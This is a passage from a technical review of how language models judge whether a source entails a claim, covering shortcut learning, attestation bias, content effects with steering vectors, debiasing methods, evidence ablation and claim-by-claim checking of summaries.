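Deleting the easy pairs from the training data creates new patterns. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed claims, and a model can learn that pattern instead. Not all datasets had the original problem. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets with a model that saw only the claims, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label.

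### Word overlap

A model can also read both texts without comparing their meanings. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models accept a claim when all its words appear in the source. Their test, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut with 30,000 pairs made from templates.

| What the model accepts | Source | Claim that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
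| Any claim built from the source's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken stretch of the source | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause or phrase of the source | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The last row is a concern for anyone who summarises technical documents, because they often contain conditions. For example, instructions for what to do if a seal has failed don't imply that a seal has failed.

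Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to treat full overlap as a sign of entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap where the source entails the claim, and only 261 where it does not. About half of those 261 have a negation in the source but not in the claim, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a 2018 Google language model that was then among the best. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS they labelled almost everything as entailed, so they were nearly always right when the claim followed. When it did not, most scores were below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects,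 so McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. HANS was also hard for crowdworkers, who averaged 76%, though three linguists reached 97%. But the crowdworkers made about as many mistakes on entailed claims as on the others, so overlap probably did not mislead them.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size, fixed most of the failures, but the improvement was partly superficial. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence patterns out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on passive sources that *did* entail the claim, probably because it had learned that a passive source means "not entailed".

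### How newer models fare

Small models with the same kind of training still fail in the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. A method for finding and countering shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baseline models classified 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailed, although only half are.

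Large language models that answer from a prompt mostly no longer use the hypothesis-only shortcut of guessing the label from the claim alone. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 279 pairs of mathematical sentences and replaced every source with the same irrelevant theorem. Four models from 2024 correctly answered "neutral" for 96 to 100% of the pairs.

Other cues still seem to help classifiers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports how well three models do after all nouns are removed from the text.

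| Model | Score on MultiNLI | Share of its lead over chance that survives without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% |

Some of the remaining lead is legitimate, since a "not" or a mismatch between verbs can determine the answer without any nouns. But a reader who doesn't know what either text is about should be less sure than this. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset designed to be hard for models, only 23 to 26% of the lead remains.

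It is also odd that all three models score below the much weaker BERT on MultiNLI. BERT had trained on hundreds of thousands of that dataset's own pairs and had learned its conventions, including its shortcuts. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore ambiguous. *Lost in Inference* (2024) concluded that large models' "incorrect" answers are mostly on pairs that people may also disagree about, and de Paiva and colleagues endorse this conclusion.

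In some datasets, classifiers can still partly predict the labels from the claim alone. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tested classifiers given only the claims from three Hebrew datasets, and they scored between 41% and 58%, where chance is 33%. On one of these datasets, two small, cheap models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with 73.7% and 79.9% of the labels, while two human annotators agreed with 82.9% and 89.1%.

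### Which way the inference runs

Anyone who buys a pump owns it, at least for a while, but someone who owns a pump may have inherited it. A model that has learned only that buying and owning are related will predict entailment in both directions. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) tests this with pairs such as "John shopped in IKEA" and "John went to IKEA", where the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse.

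The model tested, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), scored 82.9 on pairs that differ only in direction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But a version given only the claim, without the source, scored 48.9, so the higher score may partly reflect cues in the claim itself. One likely cue is the verb, since a claim with a general verb such as "went" is more likely to be entailed than one with a specific verb such as "shopped".

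Two further results suggest that RoBERTa had not learned direction. After training on directional pairs, it scored only 9.9 on telling paraphrases from unrelated sentences, which should be easier. On telling one-way inferences from true paraphrases, it scored 26.9 with ordinary prompts and 19.8 with prompts that present both orders and so cannot express a direction. Information about direction therefore raised the score by about seven points. The paper draws no firm conclusion, because no one can simply subtract the effect of the leaked labels from the score.

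Larger models make related mistakes. One source used by de Paiva and colleagues states that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group, and the claim drops the word "magnetic". All five models they initially tried labelled the claim as entailed. Dropping a detail is unsafe here, as it is in a negated sentence, because a claim about *all* monopoles covers more than the source does.

### Implied entailments

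The errors described so far involve accepting too much. *Entailed Between the Lines* argues that NLI models make the opposite error, rejecting claims that any sensible reader would accept. In its dataset, INLI, an explicit entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar. An implied entailment requires an extra step, which can involve logical reasoning, world knowledge, figurative language or an understanding of what speakers hint at.

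Google DeepMind's INLI dataset draws on four existing collections, two of indirect answers to questions and two of social norms. Gemini-Pro turned each of 10,000 items from them into a short source and an implied entailment. It then altered each implied entailment to produce an explicit entailment, a neutral claim and a contradiction, giving four claims per source and 40,000 in all. It also paraphrased most of the claims to hide stylistic clues to the label. The six researchers who built the dataset labelled a sample of 200 pairs, with three people per pair, and the majority label matched the dataset's on 93.5% of them.

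They then trained T5-XXL, a large Google language model, on each of four older datasets and tested it on INLI's entailments. Crowdworkers and a language model produced the WANLI dataset together. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of entailment apart estimated the figures in the last column.

| Training data | Explicit entailments accepted | Implied entailments accepted | Share of the training dataset's entailments that are implied |
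|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% | 9.3% |
| MultiNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% | 3.7% |
| WANLI | 90.5% | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| ANLI | 98.3% | 71.4% | 15.7% |

T5-XXL trained on INLI itself, with all four labels, reached 92.4% accuracy overall and 88.5% on implied entailments. Larger models given only eight examples in a prompt did worse. GPT-4 reached 75.3% and 64.5%, and Gemini-Pro, which had generated the data, reached 77.0% and 62.8%. In a version with the usual three labels, adding INLI to the training data raised accuracy on INLI from 77.8% to 90.9% and changed scores on the older datasets by at most 1.3 points. The skill carried over only partly to new material. A model trained on the social situations scored 79.6% on the conversations, and one trained on the conversations scored 69.5% on the social situations.

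The paper describes the scores near 50% as random guessing. Another explanation, less favorable to INLI, is that the model may have learned from the older datasets to accept only what is definitely correct, and half of the implied entailments are not definitely correct.

In one of INLI's published examples, Jeanette reluctantly files a complaint with her Homeowners Association after many attempts to resolve the noise issue with her neighbour. INLI gives the label "implied entailment" to the claim that Jeanette feels bad neighbours should be held accountable for their disruptive behaviour. But the source could easily be true and the claim false. Jeanette may care nothing for accountability and only want to sleep, or her husband may have insisted that she complain. The word "reluctantly" even counts slightly against the claim. A reader of the source would not affirm "According to the text,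 Jeanette feels that bad neighbours should be held accountable". The claim is a reasonable guess about her, so it is plausible but unsupported.

The neutral claim for the same source is that Jeanette feels bad neighbours should be held accountable for their *parking violations*. It differs from the "entailed" claim only in being less likely, since the dispute was about noise. A model that learns to separate these two learns to tell likely claims from unlikely ones, but a checker needs to tell whether the source supports a claim or only makes it likely.

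Other examples are closer to implicature. In one, Teresa asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies that she could do with a stiff drink. INLI labels it an implied entailment that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa, though Alicia could add that she plans to drink alone without contradicting herself. The paper acknowledges that an implied entailment may follow for some readers and not for others.

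This looseness may suit dialogue or fiction, but for a checker it matters whether the fourth label, "implied", stays separate. If it does, an overseer can treat such claims with suspicion. Merging it into "entailed", as the three-label experiment did, teaches the checker to accept guesses about Jeanette's opinions along with paraphrases of the text. Even the separate label is too coarse, because it also covers logical deductions, which an overseer has no reason to distrust.

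### Neutral claims that stay on the subject

Such disputes should be less common with mathematical prose. De Paiva and colleagues chose 31 sentences from the abstracts of a journal on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Three of them each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral claim for every sentence, avoiding claims that depend on knowing the mathematics. They gave the resulting 279 pairs to ten language models, all from 2023 or 2024.

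The models' overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 91%, and most of their errors were on neutral pairs. GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.9% of the contradictions and 97.8% of the entailments, but only 68.8% of the neutral pairs. Accuracy on neutral pairs ranged from 84.9% for Claude 3 to 48.4% for Llama 3, which labelled 35.5% of them contradictions and 16.1% entailments. These figures may overstate accuracy on neutral pairs, because the program that read the models' answers counted unclear ones as neutral.

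The same research found that models answered almost perfectly when the source was an irrelevant theorem. These neutral claims are harder because they are about the same things as their sources. For example, one source states that a structure is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the claim is that it is not known to have that property. Models failed to account for the restriction to one case and labelled the pair a contradiction. A summary stays on its document's subject almost by definition, so its unsupported claims will be of this harder kind.

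GPT-4 did no better with claims it wrote itself. De Paiva and colleagues had it write pairs and then label a sample of 89, and it labelled 41.4% of the claims it had intended as neutral as entailed. Some of these claims may not have been neutral, since the mathematicians did not accept every label GPT-4 had intended. Either way, it is risky to take training data from a model that cannot reliably write or recognise neutral claims.

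### Could next-word prediction be enough?

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabelled text. In principle, this could teach them entailment. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a proof based on how people choose what to write.

They begin with an unrealistically simple writer, who believes certain sentences to be true and picks among them at random. Suppose the writer has just written sentence *x*. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is true whenever *x* is, so the writer is exactly as likely to continue with *y* as to repeat *x*. If *y* could be false while *x* is true, the writer is less likely to continue with *y* than to repeat *x*. So *x* entails *y* if and only if *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), where *p*(*xy*) is the probability of a text that starts with *x* followed by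 *y*.

Real writers try to be informative and brief. Someone who has written that the pressure fell below 2 bar will hardly add that it fell below 3 bar. For writers like this, Merrill and colleagues derived a different equation:

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end)

Here "end" means that the text stops. Dividing by these terms cancels out the effect of long sentences being rarer than short ones. By this test, *x* entails *y* when *y* is as redundant after *x* as it would be after itself. According to a later correction, the equation can also hold when *y* almost contradicts *x*.

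The proof assumes a perfect language model, and the test is very hard to apply with a real one. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word claims and 10¹⁷ for ten-word claims, which is about ten million times the training data of GPT-3. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but its training data contains little evidence about *p*(*yy*), because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. Merrill and colleagues got the test to work to some extent in an artificial language with seven possible utterances.

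Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using datasets including RTE and MultiNLI. They subtracted the logarithm of the right side of the equation from that of the left, so a score near zero should indicate entailment and a higher score should indicate its absence. The scores separated entailed claims from the rest better than chance, though far from perfectly, and models that were better at predicting text separated them better. But on the main datasets, entailed claims had higher scores than the rest, the opposite of what the equation predicts, meaning that the models gave them higher probabilities as continuations.

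This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entailed. They found at least one or two per thousand, while a writer who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one in 100,000. Nearly half of the entailed sentences were repetitions, such as a restaurant reviewer insisting that the fruit in the beer was a lemon and not an orange. More than a third were summaries or conclusions. Allowing for repetition did not explain the reversal in their analysis, but allowing for conclusions might, since writers often lay out details and then draw a conclusion from them.

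The result shows that next-word prediction teaches a model something about entailment, but perhaps not how to separate entailed claims from merely plausible ones, which is what a checker needs most. Merrill and colleagues merged neutral and contradictory claims into one class, so some of the success may come from spotting contradictions. And if a high score means that a sentence is a natural continuation of the text, plausible claims will get high scores too. For example, if a log reports a failed seal and then a fall in pressure, a sentence blaming the seal is a very natural continuation, even if the log doesn't establish the cause.

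## How a model's prior beliefs distort its judgement of a source

What a language model learned in training can distort its judgement of whether a source supports a claim. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is true, but it doesn't follow from "George Bush resided in Texas". A model that answers "entailed" has relied on its prior belief instead of the source, and so has judged the claim's factual correctness rather than its faithfulness to the source.

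Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers "true" when asked about it without a source. If the model relies on this belief to judge a source, its error resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut, since it ignores the source in both cases. But this error doesn't depend on crowdworkers' writing habits, so rewording the training pairs will not remove it.

### The random-premise test

The Bush example comes from McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, who worked with pairs of short sentences from a dataset called Levy/Holt. The source and the claim in each pair mention the same two things and differ in what they say about them. One original source was "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which does entail that he is a politician from Texas. McKenna and colleagues kept the claim and both names but swapped in a random verb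 phrase, here "resided in". After the swap, almost nothing follows, so nearly every answer of "entailed" is a mistake. (They inspected the new pairs and found that 9.6% were still entailments by accident.)

McKenna and colleagues also asked each model, without showing it the source, whether the claim was true, false or unknown. All three models wrongly answered "entailed" more often for claims they believed than for other claims. The rate was 1.9 times as high for believed claims with Meta's LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (41.3% against 18.8%) and 2.0 times with Google's PaLM-540B. The team calls this *attestation bias*, on the assumption that a model believes a claim because its training text attested it. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so the bias probably starts in that training.

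Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true did not help much. It accepted slightly fewer claims of both kinds, but still accepted 39.0% of the claims it believed and 17.6% of the others.

Ordinary benchmark scores can hide this bias, because a model's prior belief often matches the right label. A model that knows Google owns YouTube will correctly accept that claim when the source states that Google bought YouTube. But if the source states only that Google owns YouTube, a model that relies on what it knows will wrongly accept the claim that Google bought it, since owning a company doesn't entail having bought it. McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether belief favoured the right label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where belief helped and 10.8 where it misled. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5, and LLaMA 65.5 and 8.1.

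### Valid arguments with false conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore some dogs are canines." Logic settles whether a syllogism is valid, whereas critics can always dispute whether one ordinary sentence entails another. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept invalid syllogisms when they find the conclusion believable. This is an example of a *content effect*, in which an argument's subject matter affects judgements of its logic.

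Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi measured the effect in ten language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 2025). They combined the 64 possible pairs of premise forms with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination appears once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one, which makes 1,280 syllogisms. Here, a "plausible" conclusion is one that is true in the real world, a narrower meaning than in the pump example. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a plausible conclusion.

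Models had to answer "valid" or "invalid". When it answered at once, without writing out any reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right this often on the part of the data held out for testing:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.00% | 60.92% |
| Invalid argument | 67.50% | 98.04% |

A model that judged only the logic would do equally well in both columns. If *A* is accuracy as a fraction, the content effect is

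CE = ½ [(*A*(valid, plausible) − *A*(valid, implausible)) + (*A*(invalid, implausible) − *A*(invalid, plausible))]

Qwen2.5-32B scores 39.08 points higher on valid arguments when they are plausible (100.00 vs. 60.92) and 30.54 points higher on invalid arguments when they are implausible (98.04 vs. 67.50). The average difference is 34.81 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 0 means that plausibility makes no difference and 1 means that it determines every answer.

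The model accepts about a third of the invalid arguments that end in a true statement, which is attestation bias again, and rejects 39% of the valid arguments that end in a false one. The second mistake gets less attention in work on unsupported claims, but a checker that makes it could remove accurate findings from a summary because they are surprising, and those may be the findings an overseer most needs to see.

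Writing out the reasoning before answering removes most of the effect. The effect fell to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to 0.014 for the newer Qwen3-14B (the paper's appendix gives 0.017). Across the ten models, it ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Qwen3-32B, the least biased model without reasoning, stayed at about 0.06.

### Where the two judgements meet inside the model

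Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid":

*v*(validity) = *μ*(judged valid) − *μ*(judged invalid)

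The *difference-in-means vector* for validity points from "invalid" towards "valid" in the model's activation space. The researchers sorted the examples by the model's own answers, whether or not those answers were correct, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid. To get a second vector, for plausibility, they asked the model whether 1,056 conclusions were true or false, and showed it each conclusion without an argument.

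To test whether the validity vector controls the model's answers, researchers added it to the activations when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This *steering* flipped nearly every answer in the late layers but almost none in the early layers. Steering with the plausibility vector had the same effect on answers of "true" and "false".

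The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues built vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

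The plausibility vector could also flip judgements of validity, and the validity vector could flip judgements of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, using one judgement's vector on the other changed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In a regression over 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.056 larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the two vectors.

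The steering results support the idea that models have a single internal signal for "true" and "follows", but there are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, written reasoning greatly reduces the content effect but leaves the vectors about as similar as before, which Bertolazzi and colleagues list as an open problem. Second, the comparison vectors are imperfect. "Valid" and "true" both express approval of a statement, while "broader term" and "harmless" do not, so some of the similarity may come from a general direction for saying yes.

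Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a *debiasing vector* by averaging the activations over all the validity questions and subtracting the average over all the plausibility questions, which should leave whatever is specific to judging an argument. They multiplied this vector by 1.5 and added it at a single layer. Without retraining or written reasoning, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

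For Qwen2.5-32B, however, accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, although the model's mistakes no longer depended much on the conclusion. The paper reports a large gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second number is identical to that model's accuracy with written reasoning and may be a copying error.

### From syllogisms to ordinary documents

Syllogisms can show that belief interferes with judgement, because their labels are certain and the same logical form can have a true or a false conclusion, but they don't measure how often this happens when a model checks a summary. Each has only two short premises, so the model never has to find the relevant sentence in a long text. Their conclusions also concern common knowledge, such as whether dogs are canines. No model has read about the pump in the log, so it can't remember whether the failed seal caused the pressure drop.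 It can only judge this likely from what it knows about seals, and neither the syllogisms nor the random-premise test measures the effect of that weaker kind of belief.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse truth with validity because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. If so, visible errors should cluster where a source departs from common knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested a task closer to checking claims against a source, in which models grade answers to questions using a supplied reference answer. The models often failed to follow the reference when it conflicted with their prior beliefs. The paper does not extend this finding to summaries or fact verification, though the same failure seems likely there.

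### Do newer models still do this?

Prior beliefs hardly distort the best models' judgement of syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and believability agree with their accuracy when the two conflict. The difference was 0.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. All three answered more than 99% of the items correctly, which leaves little room for any bias.

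The large differences for weaker models are less informative than they look. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest, at 46.9 points. But half of the 160 items use invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues count these together with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that a model with no beliefs would show a "belief bias" of 52 points if it answered "incorrect" to every item. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, recognising only 16% of the valid syllogisms.

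Results are more mixed for *defeasible* reasoning, in which a conclusion holds by default until new information undermines it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this kind of reasoning and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, including some with GPT-5.1. GPT-5-mini recognised that new evidence weakened a conclusion 95.4% of the time, but after such evidence it answered the question about entailment correctly only 20.3% of the time. A checker like this could describe the evidence accurately and still give the wrong verdict. Extended reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B, the only model that *DERELAB* compares with and without it.

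*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias in newer models that can search for information. The bias was close to zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but 42.0 and 43.5 percentage points for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. This is only indirect evidence about attestation bias, because a search agent's confirmation bias can come from a suggestion in the user's question as well as from the model's own beliefs. Still, such wide gaps between models of the same generation suggest that capability alone does not determine how biased a model is, and that anyone choosing a checker should test it on claims that are true but that the source does not support.

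### Hiding the names

If a model recognises a claim by the names in it, removing the names should make it rely on the source. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders giving their types, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". The correct answer stays the same, because exporting tons of something entails exporting it, whoever the exporter is.

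Replacing names with type labels reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy. PaLM's score rose from 31.5 to 46.6 on the pairs where belief had misled it, but fell from 79.1 to 58.1 on those where belief had helped. GPT-3.5 improved only from 10.8 to 18.8 on the misleading pairs. The share of true entailments it recognised fell from 92.3% with the original names to 75.7% with the type labels, and to 55.3% when the names were swapped for those of other well-known people and places. Models seem to reason less accurately about a familiar name in an unfamiliar situation than about "location X".

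With the names removed, the models relied more on another shortcut. They tended to answer "entailed" when the source's verb phrase was rarer than the claim's. This is right fairly often, because rare words are often more specific, as "sprint" is more specific than "run". But with type labels and random sources, the shortcut made the models 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a claim wrongly.

Some systems go further and remove the content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that scored systems on 960 syllogisms, rewarding both accuracy and a low content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lowered the effect substantially by reducing each syllogism to its abstract structure before judging it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used Qwen 3 4B, a small model that reasons poorly and has a high content effect. The model only translated the syllogisms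 into formulas, and a logic program judged them.

These methods suit syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their form. In ordinary documents, a checker may need the information that names carry. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France" only for a reader who knows that Paris is in France, and replacing "Paris" with "location X" removes that information. Replacing names is therefore more useful as a test than as a routine step. If a verdict changes when the names are replaced, and the inference doesn't depend on basic facts about what they refer to, the model was probably relying on memory.

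### Training on sources that are false

Another option is to train the model on examples where remembering facts doesn't help. Cheng, Li and colleagues did this in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (2025). They extracted rules from news articles with a program that compares how verb phrases are used. One rule is that a person who was assassinated in a place died in that place. They filled the rules with random names of the right type to produce training pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". Both sentences are false, but the first entails the second. They used 5,500 pairs like this and 5,500 in which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

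They used the random-premise test to measure attestation bias, calculated as the model's acceptance rate for claims it already believed minus its acceptance rate for other claims. For comparison, they also tried prompts with four worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original bias | With worked reasoning | After counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
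| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Training cut the bias by more than half in every model. It also improved accuracy on Levy/Holt pairs with well-known names swapped in, where memory interferes most. Llama-3-8B rose from 59.1 to 71.0 and Llama-3-70B from 69.6 to 76.7, on a score where guessing gives about 50. The worked reasoning lowered both models' scores on the same pairs, to 55.0 and 67.3, although it had reduced their bias. So the benefit of written reasoning on syllogisms does not extend to every kind of inference.

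The training pairs have the same simple form as the Levy/Holt test, two names and a verb phrase, which probably explains part of the gain. Training changed scores by less than a point in either direction on SNLI, whose captions mostly contain no names. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained for one task and don't know how far the benefit extends. The idea should also suit longer documents, since anyone can alter a fact in an article and ask for judgements based on the altered version, but their results don't show how well that would work.

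### Asking about examples the model believes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, use the bias rather than trying to remove it. Asked whether "lions are fed on hay" entails "lions eat hay", a model is likely to answer no because lions eat meat. But if it replaces lions with animals that really are fed on hay, such as horses, it will judge that they eat hay too. When the source is true, any claim it entails must also be true, so the model's belief in the claim becomes a reasonable guide to whether the source entails it.

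The method has the model generate about ten true variants of the source by replacing its names with others of the same type. The model then judges the corresponding claim for each variant, and the program averages the scores. On Levy/Holt, where a system that accepts every claim scores 0, GPT-3.5 improved from 23.9 to 35.5 and Llama-3-70B from 36.7 to 50.9. A single variant raised the benchmark scores to 31.2 and 41.9, while replacing the names with type labels changed them by only about two points.

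Much of the bias remains even with the full method. Llama-3-70B scored 69.6 on pairs where its prior belief favours the right label and 23.8 on pairs where it favours the wrong one, compared with 81.1 and almost exactly 0 originally. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the model did worse on the easier pairs. The method also needs many calls to the model for each claim and makes the model rely more on the shortcut based on rare verb phrases.

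More seriously, the method can raise the scores of plausible but unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues point out that a claim can be true in many examples without being entailed, so they ask for varied ones. But suppose the model looks for cases similar to the pump, in which a seal failed and the pressure then fell. The seal probably was the cause in most of the cases it thinks of. Averaging over them would raise the score of the causal claim, because the method measures only how often a claim is true when the source is.

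### Taking the evidence away

A direct way to test whether a verdict depends on the source is to delete the relevant part and ask again. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this with models that label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cite sentences as evidence for the verdict. In each of four rounds, their program removes the sentences the model just cited and asks for a new verdict. A model that relies on the source should soon answer that there is not enough information.

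The table gives results on FEVER, a large collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. The last two columns show how much of each model's initial accuracy remained. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the original label.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Kept after one removal | Kept after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
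| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

A model can legitimately keep some accuracy after the first removal, because another sentence in the article may support the same claim. That explanation is much weaker after four removals, yet Llama-3.1-8B still kept almost a third of its accuracy.

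Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and their evidence made the model more accurate but far less dependent on that evidence. Deng and colleagues measured this dependence as *immediate sensitivity*, the percentage of accuracy lost after the first removal, which fell from 43.79 to 10.75. Accuracy alone would have made the fine-tuned model look like a much better checker. Sensitivity may have fallen partly because Deng and colleagues left out the FEVER claims whose correct label is "not enough information", so the fine-tuning data had no examples in which that answer was right. A dataset with neutral pairs, such as MultiNLI, might not have reduced the model's dependence on evidence in the same way.

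Their own training method, REAL, supplies the missing examples. Each claim appears once with the full set of sentences *S* and once with *S′*, from which the program has removed the supporting or refuting evidence. The loss has one term for each version:

loss = −log *P*(correct label and evidence | claim, *S*) − log *P*(not enough information, no evidence | claim, *S′*)

A model can't make both terms small by remembering whether the claim is true, because the two terms share the same claim and differ only in the source. This works only if the program removes all the evidence, but FEVER's annotators often marked just enough sentences to settle a claim. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that at least two of them chose.

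With REAL, immediate sensitivity rose to 99.06, and accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Although the model had trained only on FEVER, its sensitivity was still between 92 and 96 on claims about science, climate and COVID-19. But its accuracy on the climate claims was 74.9%, against 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinarily fine-tuned model may have got some of the additional answers right only because it remembered them, but that is hard to establish from the scores.

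REAL seems the most promising of these remedies for a checker because it trains the model to abstain when a source covers the right subject but lacks the decisive sentence. However, the accompanying test can reward a model for citing evidence that doesn't support its verdict. Suppose a model accepts the claim that the failed seal caused the pressure drop, and cites the sentences about the seal and the pressure. If the program deletes both sentences and the model then withdraws its verdict, it gets full marks for sensitivity, even though those sentences never showed that the seal caused the drop.

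## Checking an answer claim by claim against a document

A summary may make dozens of claims about a document of several hundred sentences, so many checking systems take it apart before judging anything. Suppose a summary of the pump log reads:

> The pump had an inspection on 3 March. The next day, its failed seal caused the pressure to fall below 2 bar.

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Split the answer into atomic claims. Here there are four: the inspection, the failed seal, the fall in pressure and the causal link between the last two.
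2. Complete each claim from its context so that it makes sense alone. "Its seal" becomes "the pump's seal", and "the next day" becomes "on 4 March".
3. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
4. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole answer.

The number of judgements grows quickly. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, mention machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words with 26 to 41 atomic claims each. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements per biography.

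### What the split can lose

A careless split of the sentence about the seal produces only two claims, that the pump's seal had failed and that the pressure fell below 2 bar on 4 March. The log supports both, so the checker accepts the sentence without judging the claim that one caused the other. The plant manager still reads that the seal was to blame. A careless split can drop any word that relates two events, including "because", "despite" and "after".

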